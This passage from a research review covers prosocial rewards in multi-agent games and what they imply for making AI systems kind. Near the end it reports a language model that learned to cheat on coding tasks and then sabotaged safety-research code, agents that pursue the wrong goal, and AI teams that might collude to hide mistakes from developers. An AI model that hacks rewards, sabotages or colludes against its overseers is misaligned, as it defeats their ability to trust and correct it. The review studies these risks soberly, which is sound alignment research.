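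This method requires a view of the whole game and recordings of groups that differ in resilience. It can't infer much from groups that all collapse in the same way. The agents don't choose their reward, and an agent that could drop the inferred part would have only the game's own reward, which carries the usual incentive to overharvest.

### Code written by language models

Language models can write a reward as a short program and revise it based on how agents trained on it behave. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) applies this to teams that share a single task. The method selects programs by the agents' success at the original task and ignores the amount of reward each program gives, since a program could otherwise score well by giving large bonuses. The language model also receives feedback on how the agents' actions depend on each other and how evenly they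 divide the work.

As of October 2026, no study seems to have tested such reward programs in Cleanup or Harvest. In the closest work, the model writes the policy itself instead of a reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Python policies for Cleanup and Gathering. All agents in a game ran the same program, and the model revised it over several rounds. In this version of Cleanup, each use of the cleaning beam reduced the agent's reward by 1.

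The experiment gave the model feedback on either the reward alone or the reward together with efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace (how little the agents attack each other). Gallego reports that the fuller feedback did as well or better on every measure, in both games and with both models. One reason is that a group may earn little either because nobody cleans or because too many agents clean, and the extra measures help the model tell which. With the fuller feedback, its programs included schedules that sent more or fewer agents to clean depending on the waste, and rules that divided the apples by territory.

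This approach needs full knowledge of the game's code and control over every agent's program. Since all agents run the same program, they are as closely related as players that share a reward network. The program contains no prosocial reward that an agent could drop, but an agent free to change its own copy could still gain by skipping its turn at the river. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* found that the search produced different procedures for writing the policies when the designer gave it different welfare goals.

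### Whose success the outer loop measures

The group returns below come from different games and baselines, so they can't rank the methods.

| Method | What the outer loop measures | Test | Group return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved shared reward network | return of all five players | Cleanup and Harvest, five agents | about the same as inequity-averse agents |
| Payments | payer's own return | Cleanup, two agents | above inequity-averse agents |
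| D3C | each agent's return after sharing | Cleanup, five agents | above selfish agents |
| Reward inferred from rankings | group's resilience | apple harvesting, two agents | held up better under disruption |
| Policies written by a language model | group's reward, alone or with other measures | Cleanup and Gathering | as high or higher with the other measures |

Gradients can apparently replace evolution in finding a prosocial reward, but only if the outer loop already measures the group's welfare. When it measured only the return of the agent rewarding others, agents exchanged rewards, or exploitation emerged if only one side could give rewards. D3C falls in between, because each agent follows its own return, but after sharing, that return depends on the other agents. D3C failed with more than two players when agents followed their original returns, which also suggests that the outer loop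 must take the group into account.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could change only the fourth step, adjusting the incentives to raise the group's return instead of the giver's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one giver, the giver gains 1 by defecting and its partner loses 2. Changing the incentives alone wouldn't stop the giver from defecting, because they aren't part of its own reward. The outer loop would also have to adjust the reward the giver's policy learns from, as evolution did in Wang and colleagues' work.

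## Whether cooperation survives new partners, payoffs and games

In most of the experiments so far, agents faced the same partners, payoffs and game in testing as in training. So their cooperation might depend on habits they had formed with each other, or on reward weights that happened to suit one game. In several studies, researchers changed these conditions. Some froze the agents' policies first, which tests what the agents had already learned. Others let the agents keep learning, which tests whether the added reward still promotes cooperation.

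### Unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested agents with partners they had never met. Agents train in a game for as long as their designer likes. The researchers then freeze the trained policies and mix them with players from a separately trained background population. The map and the rules stay the same, so a lower score is probably due to the new partners.

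In some test scenarios, the unfamiliar background players are a minority, and in others they outnumber the agents under test. Another scenario fills every place with copies of one trained policy, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. The main score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the background players.

The researchers trained the background players by rewarding particular events in the game, then combined the resulting behaviours with simple code. One background player in Cleanup cleans the water only while other players are cleaning, so an agent that never cleans gets no help from it.

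Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms in 21 games. For most games they trained one version of each agent on its own reward and another on the average reward of the group. The table gives the average return per agent for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall score:

| Game | Training partners: own reward | Training partners: group reward | Test scenarios: own reward | Test scenarios: group reward |
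| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleanup | 0 | 189 | 110 | 208 |
| Harvest | 16 | 66 | 16 | 19 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 | 19 | 17 | 8 |
| Stag Hunt | 27 | 25 | 28 | 16 |

(The test columns average the published returns over each game's scenarios with background players. In the last two games, eight players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting and meet in pairs, and the mix of tokens each carries determines its payoff.)

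In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained on group reward earned more than twice as much as selfish agents when they played with each other, but less than half as much in the test scenarios. In one Stag Hunt scenario, they earned 3.7 each, while selfish agents earned 20.8. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had met only cooperators in training and never learned how to respond to defectors. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents could be exploited in much the same way.

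Cleanup is the main exception. Only agents trained on group reward learned to play it significantly better than random. With V-MPO, they outscored selfish agents in all six scenarios, but with OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent games, selfish agents did better in three of the six.

Selfish V-MPO agents earned nothing in Cleanup when they played only with each other, but 110 each in the tests, presumably because some background players cleaned for them. The main score therefore counts free-riding as a success. It may also undervalue agents trained on group reward, because background players earned more on average alongside them than alongside selfish agents. In Chicken, this gain was very large, though it made the background players' earnings slightly less equal because not all of them found a generous partner to exploit.

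This benefit to strangers disappeared in the cooking and chemistry games, where agents trained on group reward often failed to learn their part of the work. An agent that receives a share of what its teammates produce may learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

In the scenario with copies, where one policy filled every place, the V-MPO agents' average return in Cleanup fell from 189 to 14. This is probably because the original group had divided into cleaners and eaters, much as McKee and colleagues' altruists split into givers and takers. In Harvest, the return stayed at 66 because every agent can leave apples on the ground at the same time, so the group doesn't need specialists.

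In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. They kept the same main score but recommended also measuring how the background players fare and how equally they share their earnings. Harm to those players could be a sign that the agents would also harm people.

A public contest showed that the main score can mislead. Twenty-three teams entered, and the organisers tested the final entries in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated each entry's prosocial abilities. They used labels for the kinds of cooperation each scenario demands, and a statistical model in which an agent is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds the demand. An agent that does well only when a scenario demands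 no cooperation gets a low estimate, however high its total score.

The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winner reportedly used hand-written rules for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have optimised for scenarios where cooperation hardly mattered. Their estimates depend on the quality of the labels, which they consider too sparse and partly redundant.

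### Training with a mixture of partners

If agents fail with strangers because their training partners were too alike, more varied partners might help. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) created such partners by giving agents different social value orientations. They used the version with cosine and sine weights, which McKee and colleagues had replaced with a target angle. Four agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° learned two-player versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents with higher angles collected more of the tokens for cooperating, whereas four selfish agents behaved much alike.

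The researchers then froze the four agents and trained a new one against them. The new agent had no prosocial reward, so it learned whatever earned it the most. They then tested it in ten Melting Pot scenarios, with partners that included players who always cooperated, players who always defected and players who copied the other player's last move (tit-for-tat). They ran the same procedure in a five-player mushroom game, where some mushrooms reward only the eater and others reward only the rest of the group.

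The scores run from 0 for the worst agent in each scenario to 1 for the best:

| Game | Trained against varied partners | Trained against selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Varied partners gave the best result only in the Stag Hunt. There the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and usually to defect against defectors, while an agent trained against selfish partners always defected. In Chicken, the new agent also learned to respond to its partner, by giving way to defectors and exploiting cooperators, but this didn't raise its score. (The paper says that an agent in the Stag Hunt earns the same from a defector whether it cooperates or defects. By its own payoff table, cooperating earns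 0 and defecting earns 2.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent learned to defect against everyone. The varied partners it trained with had each learned either to always cooperate or to always defect, and defecting is the best reply to both. When the agent later met partners who would have rewarded cooperation, it exploited them once and then they stopped cooperating. Partners who reciprocate would have given it a reason to cooperate in training, but varying how much weight partners put on others' rewards did not produce any.

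Even the gain in the Stag Hunt may be due to chance, since it is only 0.02 and the researchers trained with just three random seeds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that all defected still differed by 0.04, which Madhushani and colleagues could not explain. Varied skill also seems to have mattered more than varied generosity in the mushroom game. Training against selfish partners together with earlier, less capable versions of them gave the best result, 0.846. Adding such versions to the varied partners gave 0.764.

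An agent trained in this way cooperates in the Stag Hunt because cooperating with a cooperator earns it more reward than defecting, not because it has any concern for its partners. Exposure to altruists has therefore taught it to recognise them.

### Payoffs that change during training

If every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma doubles, players face the same dilemma, but an added reward of a fixed size may no longer be large enough to make them cooperate. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* studies payoffs that change while agents are still learning.

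One of the methods it tests, MATE, has agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount x. For these tokens to make cooperation worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma, x must be at least as large as both

P − S and (T − R)/3

With payoffs of R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, a token worth 1 is just enough. If the payoffs grow fivefold, the token has to be worth 5.

The paper's own method, DRIVE, calculates the added reward from the agents' current rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has given from its own reward.

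Suppose one player defects and earns 0 while the other cooperates and averages −3. The reply is the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, or −3 − 0 = −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns −1 and defecting earns −3. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns −2. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which choice is better.

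The researchers compared the methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in a twelve-player Harvest. Each condition had 20 runs of 4,000 training rounds. Apart from a condition with constant payoffs, there were four patterns of change:

- The payoffs rose steadily to five times their original size.
- They shrank steadily to about 2% of their original size.
- They started at ten times their original size and rose in steps.
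- They rose and fell repeatedly while tending towards zero.

With constant payoffs, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coins and Harvest. DRIVE hardly changed when payoffs grew steadily, shrank steadily or changed in steps. When payoffs fluctuated, its cooperation dropped briefly at points where rewards were so close to zero that there was almost no dilemma left, but it soon recovered. MATE stayed as cooperative only when payoffs rose steadily in Harvest. Under all the other changes it became much less cooperative, sometimes less so than agents with no added reward.

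The threshold for x explains why MATE fails when payoffs grow, but not why it fails when they shrink, because a token worth 1 is then more than large enough. Perhaps a token worth many times more than anything in the game gives agents a reason to pursue tokens rather than cooperate.

Yang and colleagues' incentive method held up in four-player Coins but deteriorated in the other games. One reason may be the cap on incentives, which the researchers set to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player loses 1 by cooperating under the original payoffs, so once the payoffs have more than tripled, the loss is greater than the largest incentive.

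Inequity aversion did no better than ordinary learning in either version of Coins. Its weights seem a more likely cause than the changing payoffs, since doubling all rewards also doubles the penalties for inequality. The study used α = 5 and β = 0.05, which Hughes and colleagues had found best for Cleanup and Harvest. With these weights and the study's payoff table, exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be worth 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, still better than the −1 from cooperating. The guilt weight, β, would have to exceed one third for cooperating to be the better choice.

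All these changes applied equally to every agent and kept the order of the payoffs. The study doesn't test what happens if apples become more valuable to only some agents, or if a change removes the reason to cooperate. The agents also kept training throughout, so the results are about the added reward, not about whether a trained policy would keep working without further training.

### Agents that act for people

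A further problem for a cooperative agent that works for one person among many is that the others may not use one. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) studied this in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, using software that decides when to run household appliances. Electricity costs more when demand is high, so consumers who all choose the same convenient time raise the price for each other.

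In one example, two consumers each run an appliance for ten hours and prefer to start at the same time. If both do, each pays $500. If one waits until the other has finished, each pays $250 for electricity, but the one who waits also bears inconvenience worth $300. Their combined cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but the one who waits bears $550 instead of $500, so neither has a reason to wait if they face the choice only once. Both are better off if they take turns waiting on different days.

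The researchers reduced this to a simple repeated game:

| Choices | Cost to first consumer | Cost to second consumer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both use the preferred time | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first uses it | 0 | 1 + p |
| Both move away | 2 + p | 2 + p |

Here p lies between 0 and 1 and measures inconvenience. Taking turns can be stable only if p is smaller than δ, the weight a consumer gives to the next round relative to the current one. Simulated learners with p = 0.5 usually settled on the preferred time when δ was 0.51, and took turns more often when δ was 0.95.

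Perera and colleagues then added a bonus for cooperating. An agent receives it only if it gave up its best available schedule, its own cost is below its usual level, and the other consumers' costs are also down. The agent can work this out from the published price and total demand, without knowing anyone else's preferences or earnings. The bonus therefore rewards mutual benefit, and an agent that only gives things up, like E in the Cleanup example, would never receive it.

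With the bonus, simulated populations took turns even at δ = 0.51. Two reinforcement-learning agents also learned to alternate, and two agents with two appliances each found the cheaper of two stable schedules more often. This success required a very strong bonus, weighted at 99% in the learning signal, with the actual cost weighted at 1%.

The researchers also paired a population that used the bonus with one that didn't. Both lost less than they would have if neither had used it, so a population wasn't worse off for adopting the bonus first. When δ was low, however, the population without the bonus gained more, because adopters were more likely to begin by giving way.

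The paper concludes that adopting the bonus is advantageous whatever the other side does, but its own formulas cast doubt on this. If two consumers alternate, their average costs, with later rounds counting less, are

gives way first: (1 + p)/(1 + δ)

uses the preferred time first: δ(1 + p)/(1 + δ)

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.51, these come to 0.99 and 0.51. If two adopters are equally likely to take either role, each has an expected cost of 0.75. A consumer facing an adopter who always gives way first would therefore do better without the bonus. Each side might wait for the other to adopt the bonus, which would make the choice of agent a game of Chicken.

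No people took part in these experiments. The consumers without the bonus were simulated learners with the original payoffs, and real households might resent an arrangement that these learners accept.

### A different game

Agents trained in one grid game generally can't play another. In Melting Pot, the games can differ in what agents see and which actions they have, so researchers train a new population for each. The same reward formula can be used to train the new agents, but the evidence on whether it still works is discouraging. Inequity aversion needed a different penalty in Cleanup than in Harvest, and its usual weights would not support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Wang and colleagues' evolved networks also differed between the two grid games, and nobody seems to have trained agents in one game with a network evolved in the other.

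Language models can carry a policy from one game to another because the rules and choices can be written as text. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (ICLR 2025). They fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They wrote the moral rewards by hand, whereas fine-tuning for values usually relies on people's judgements of a model's answers. One reward was utilitarian and added up both players' payoffs. Another was deontological (rule-based) and penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

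The model learned moral strategies from these rewards, and moral fine-tuning could also make it abandon a selfish strategy it had learned. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games with two actions.

How much this says about the model's values depends on the new game. The combined payoffs in the three textbook games from the start of this report are:

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
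| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |

In all three games, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating raises the total payoff, whatever the other player does. A model that had merely learned to pick the cooperative action would therefore look like a perfect utilitarian, and it would never break the deontological rule either. A game where defecting produces the larger total is a better test, because a utilitarian should then defect, while a model that had only learned to cooperate would not.

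Games with two labelled actions also leave out much of what makes Cleanup difficult. The later language-model experiments in Port of Mars and in Guo and colleagues' Harvest variant used richer games but relied on prompts instead of moral fine-tuning. It remains open whether moral fine-tuning on a simple game would have kept Guo and colleagues' teams from exhausting the apples.

### Hidden, noisy and false information

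Most prosocial rewards require information about other agents' rewards. A designer can usually supply it during training, and a finished policy may no longer need it. Melting Pot lets agents see each other's rewards in training but not in the tests, so Leibo and colleagues expect policies that rely on this information to do poorly. Wang and colleagues' policies might be among them, because one of their inputs, the intrinsic reward, depends on the rewards all agents receive. No published test seems to have removed this input.

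Some methods avoid the problem, including the influence reward, the energy bonus and Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward, which needs only the partner's last move.

If an agent's reward includes the sum of the others' rewards, errors in observing those rewards slow down learning but cancel out over time, provided they are too high as often as too low. Errors don't cancel in the inequality penalties, because each penalty counts differences in only one direction. In the Cleanup example, B and C both have a smoothed reward of 4, so neither should envy the other. Suppose B observes the difference with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Counting the times C appears behind as zero, C appears ahead by 0.4 on average. With α = 5, this lowers B's reward by 5/4 × 0.4 = 0.5 per step, five times what B earns from apples.

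Wang and colleagues proposed evolving reward networks with noisy information, but nobody seems to have done so. Such an experiment could test whether evolution would then favour simple sums over comparisons between agents.

False information is harder to deal with, because agents may gain by supplying it. If A could make its smoothed reward look like 0 instead of 8, E's envy would fall from 25 to 15 per step. B, C and D would stop envying A and would feel guilty towards it, even though A is the richest of the five. With summed rewards, hiding apples would hurt A, because helping it would seem less worthwhile to the others. A would do better to exaggerate how much it gains when they clean.

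*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* analyses dishonesty in DRIVE but doesn't test it experimentally. If a defector in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't report its reward, it keeps its payoff of 0 and its partner keeps −3. The paper argues that silence brings no stable advantage because a silent agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange, but in a single round the defector gains from it.

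In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that does report its reward, even if other neighbours don't reply, because the reporting agent's reward depends only on the lowest reply. For the same reason, a single neighbour that falsely claims to be doing very badly can impose a large penalty, however many others tell the truth. This contradicts the paper's suggestion that the method can cope with false replies as long as most are truthful.

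### Limits of measurement

Few of these studies repeat their training often enough to detect moderate differences. The first Melting Pot results come from one training run per game for each type of agent, and those for *Melting Pot 2.0* and for varied partners come from three. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. With five runs, as in the influence experiments, it extends about 1.2, and with the 20 runs used for changing payoffs, about 0.5. Testing a policy in more episodes doesn't help, because the main uncertainty is whether another training run would produce a similar policy.

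Tuning creates a different bias. In the study of changing payoffs, the common training settings were chosen by looking at DRIVE and its rivals in two of the test games, but the inequity weights were kept from Cleanup and Harvest, which may make a rival that uses them look worse than it is. Searching for the best weights in each new game would be fairer to that rival, but the comparison would no longer show whether a method works without retuning.

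Scores from different studies are hard to combine even when the games share a name, because the number of players and other settings vary. In the version of Harvest used to study changing payoffs, an episode lasts 250 steps instead of 1,000, and each agent loses 0.01 reward at every step. The study's main measure for this game is sustainability, so a group that ate very little could score well if it ate late. The study also reports total reward and equality in an appendix.

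Converting returns to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the scale depends on which agents are in the comparison. If three agents earn 20, 30 and 40, their scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth agent that earns nothing raises the first two scores to 0.5 and 0.75, although neither agent has played any better. The top of the scale can be misleading too. In one Cleanup scenario, agents trained specifically for that scenario earned 160 each, while V-MPO agents trained on group reward earned 251 without having seen it.

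Total and average returns don't show who did the work and who benefited. An equality measure helps, but Melting Pot's version counts negative returns as zero, so it treats an agent that others have fined heavily the same as one that earned nothing. Even a complete list of returns wouldn't distinguish a willing cleaner from an agent that others had driven away from the apples. To tell them apart, researchers also have to record what each agent did and how it responded when its partners changed.

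## What the experiments imply about instilling altruism in AI systems

Some AI researchers hope that systems trained among other agents will become kind, because agents that get along with others do better. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued against this in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Wang and colleagues' experiments with evolved rewards seem to support the hope, since selection on group success made their agents cooperate. The strength of that support depends on what the agents learned to pursue and who belonged to the group.

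### Why AI systems might not become kind

Soares acknowledges some evidence for the hopeful view. Sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, so sociopathy doesn't seem to be a large advantage. People can often tell who only pretends to care about them, so a person may benefit from caring sincerely.

Soares replies that kindness is only one way to get this advantage. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making them better allies. But an agent could also become a trusted ally without valuing anyone else's good, either through a record of honesty or by making its reasoning easy for others to inspect.

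Agents that adopt some of each other's goals can differ in how much weight they give those goals, how long they stay patient, and what kinds of cheating they watch for. How people do this depends on the conditions our ancestors lived in and on brains made of slow neurons with a limited energy supply. Soares expects that a very different mind would end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kindness. Power corrupts people, for example, and might corrupt an AI in a different way that nobody had thought to guard against.

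Empathy may also depend on how a brain is built. Soares suggests that people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone's pain can hurt. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, so the same training might fail to produce empathy. He offers this account of brains as an illustration, not an established fact.

Even a kind AI might not stay kind once it examined its own goals. Suppose it is kind to people it can see but not to people far away. It could remove the inconsistency by being kind to everyone or by dropping kindness altogether.

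Soares has since made similar arguments with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI can act nicely 95% of the time without being 95% nice, because it may have many other reasons to act that way. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that AI systems could kill people without hating them. He said that if the systems were indifferent to people and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect.

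Yudkowsky drew a related lesson from biology earlier, in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). He argues that Wynne-Edwards and others liked the idea of predators that limit their own breeding, then looked for a reason evolution would produce them. Yudkowsky accepts that group selection is possible but thinks it requires very demanding conditions. He cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3% and groups of pure altruists were twice as fit as purely selfish ones. Both types survived, but selfishness took over completely when either the group size or the fitness reduction doubled.

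Yudkowsky also points to Wade's beetles, which ate more eggs and larvae when Wade selected for small populations. He concludes that people predict the outcome they find beautiful and overlook uglier ways of meeting the same criterion. But he leaves out the other half of the experiment, in which group selection did produce restraint because restraint raised the score.

### Replies from people who would design the reward

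Steven Byrnes, who studies human social drives as a possible model for AI, agreed in a reply to Soares's post that developers shouldn't rely on a blind evolutionary search among cooperating AIs. But he distinguished evolution from learning within a lifetime. Evolution gave people innate social drives, which influence what each person comes to want. If researchers understood the drives, they could write something similar into an AI's reward without repeating the evolution that produced them.

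Another commenter added that our ancestors' circumstances affect kindness today only through the brains we inherited, so someone who understood the design could copy or change it without knowing its history. Hughes and colleagues did this on a small scale when they borrowed inequity aversion from economics instead of evolving it. The commenter also expects an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, to avoid changes that would remove that value. The commenter concedes that getting an agent to that point is probably hard, so the reply weakens Soares's argument about reflection but doesn't refute it.

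Byrnes describes four social rewards in people in *Social drives 1* (2025). Some resemble rewards that researchers have tried in the grid games:

| Reward | What produces it | Closest counterpart in the games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathy | a friend's pleasure | adding others' rewards to one's own |
| Approval | a friend's pleasure while thinking about oneself | a reward for reputation |
| Schadenfreude | an enemy's displeasure | a negative weight on others' rewards |
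| Provocation | an enemy's displeasure while thinking about oneself | none |

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers how to use these drives in a hypothetical AI that learns the way the brain does. It proposes leaving out the two hostile rewards. Sympathy Reward alone might lead a powerful AI to keep everyone on heroin, because the reward counts people's pleasure and ignores whatever else they want. Approval Reward is supposed to counteract this by making the AI take pride in honesty and in respecting people's wishes.

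Byrnes worries that Approval Reward works in people partly because they might get caught. A system far more powerful than us would have little to fear, and it could win our approval by manipulating us. But people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, and they have no reason to manipulate a character who doesn't exist. In a comment under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on AI, but no proof that it can't.

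Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questions whether kindness is as unusual as Soares and Yudkowsky think. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'*, he finds it quite plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice, much as people are to animals. In a reply to Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says Yudkowsky's argument gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and machine-learning systems about 0%. He objects that this assumes from the start that kindness is too strange for other processes to produce often. Christiano thinks people would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker beings, and even a millionth of a powerful AI's resources might matter a great deal to us. But both sides have only the human species as an example, which is weak evidence about other kinds of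 mind.

John Wentworth, one of the people whose views Soares was answering, calls it an empirical question which concepts of this kind other minds would share. He thinks they are more likely to share the concept of niceness than that of human values as a whole, though perhaps only in a world made up mainly of human minds.

### What the games add

Soares and Yudkowsky don't deny that selection can produce cooperation. Wang and colleagues add an example in a game that is hard to learn. Their method didn't need the demanding conditions of Yudkowsky's simulation, because all members of a group shared one reward network, so none could have a more selfish network than the others.

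The researchers had to arrange this sharing because networks belonging to single agents tended to evolve to be selfish when partners were chosen at random. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation did not select for group success, and the social reward that evolved could be positive or negative, depending on the conditions.

McAvoy and colleagues' result is better evidence that a social tendency can arise without anyone selecting for it, because the less selfish learning rules spread through individual success. The result depended on partners who stayed together and gained from each other's cooperation. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that it would carry over to advanced AI and people. In the slides of his *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he argues that such an AI would have nothing to gain by returning our favours.

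The games also support Soares's point that agents can produce the benefits of kindness by other means. In various versions of Cleanup and Harvest, groups did better because agents had a simulated form of guilt, fined each other, signalled where the apples were, paid for cleaning or followed a schedule. Selecting on group return alone would reward any of these. *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, in Science News, describes other researchers' simulations of guilt, in which players gave up points after defecting. This self-imposed penalty nudged them to cooperate, and it can work even if a player doesn't value its partner's good at all.

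The details mattered too, as Soares would expect, since Cleanup and Harvest favoured different rewards.

Soares's point about empathy is harder to test with these agents, because the program gives every reward network the other players' rewards as exact numbers, on the same scale as the agent's own. If people do model others with the machinery they use for themselves, they evolved a rough equivalent of this input. An AI working with people would have to infer what is good for them, and it could harm them by getting this wrong, as altruistic partners sometimes did in Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen.

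The agents couldn't change their reward network by learning, and they never examined their own goals. The experiments therefore don't help us judge whether a kind agent would stay kind after reflecting on its goals.

### From the reward to the learned goal

In Wang and colleagues' method, selection on group success shapes the reward, and the reward then shapes the policy. At either step, the result can differ from what the designer wanted. At the first, the best reward may include something that isn't part of fitness, such as the penalty for thirst in Singh and colleagues' experiment. At the second, rewards make the behaviour that earns them more likely, but a policy can earn them without pursuing what they measure.

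Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a clear example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents in the video game CoinRun, rewarding them for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided obstacles skilfully, so they had kept their abilities but were pursuing the wrong goal. This happened much less often if the coin had also been moved in a small share of the training levels.

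More recent evidence comes from large language models. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The tasks rewarded the same cheating both times, so the reward alone can't have determined what else the model learned.

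The same uncertainty applies to agent E in the Cleanup example. Suppose that its reward includes the others' apples and that, like Wang and colleagues' agents, it observes its latest intrinsic reward. At least three learned goals would lead it to clean, and two changes to the game could tell them apart:

| What E has learned to pursue | Clean water no longer makes apples grow | The intrinsic-reward input always shows its highest value |
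| --- | --- | --- |
| apples for the others | stops cleaning | keeps cleaning |
| clean water | keeps cleaning | keeps cleaning |
| a high reading on the input | stops cleaning | stops cleaning |

These predictions assume that E notices the change and doesn't clean from habit. Nobody seems to have run either test on Wang and colleagues' agents. All three versions of E might behave identically in every training game, which is the difficulty Soares and Yudkowsky describe with their 95% example. Only the first version pursues the others' good, and even it might do so as a means to something else.

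The CoinRun result suggests that designers could partly address this by training agents in games where these goals lead to different behaviour, so that only an agent pursuing the others' apples does well. They would still have to think of the wrong goals in advance. Byrnes's approach faces the same problem, because choosing a good reward doesn't determine what the AI will want. In his reply to Soares, he hopes for a science that could predict an AI's goals from its innate drives and training environment, but says researchers haven't invented it yet.

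### Who counts as a member of the group

Wang and colleagues' reward network has five inputs, one for each player, so its output can't reflect effects on anyone outside the game. Suppose an agent could clear waste by pushing it into another group's river. The agent loses 1 by doing this, its four companions gain 3 in total, and the other group loses 10. The agent's own group gains 2 overall, so selection on group return favours the act, although the two groups together lose 8. If selection also compares the two groups' networks when choosing which to copy, the other group's loss gives the first group's network a further advantage.

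Rosseau and colleagues' reward has no sharp boundary, because the weight an agent gives another depends on how much of their genotype they share. A person who shared none of an AI's genotype would still have a weight of 0.

Byrnes has made a similar objection to evolving kindness among AIs in a simulation. The AIs might develop social instincts towards each other but not towards people. Evolution would probably tie these instincts to rough signs that another AI is present, and nobody could predict whether people would trigger them. A critic answered that AIs raised among realistic simulated people would need a strangely specific detector to treat real people differently. This answer is reasonable if the simulation contains people, but Wang and colleagues' population contained only artificial agents.

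People's concern for others has uncertain limits. Byrnes thinks we have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking and speech sounds, among other things. These detectors reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about whether flies deserve concern. An AI with similar drives could fail to care about people, or it could care about teddy bears and spend resources on them that people needed. Christiano's hope that an AI would leave people a small share of its resources also depends on people being among the weaker beings it cares about.

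The Melting Pot tests suggest that agents trained on group reward can benefit strangers who take a teammate's place in the same game. But the tests didn't include anyone affected by the game without playing in it, which is the position many people would be in when AI agents work together.

### Choosing among teams of AI agents

An AI developer would come closest to group selection by giving several teams of agents the same project, keeping the team with the best joint result and building the next round of teams from it. Muir chose among cages of hens in much the same way. If every member of a team runs the same model, they are as closely related as players with a shared reward network, and none can spread a more selfish version of the model at the others' expense. We should then expect selection to favour agents that help each other.

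A commenter on *AI and Evolution* argues against Hendrycks that groups of altruistic AIs can outcompete groups of selfish ones. But the AIs in such a group are altruistic towards each other, and the group may not include the people they work for. Hendrycks warns that mechanisms such as competition between groups could backfire. A team whose members helped each other hide mistakes from the developer might also get the best joint result.

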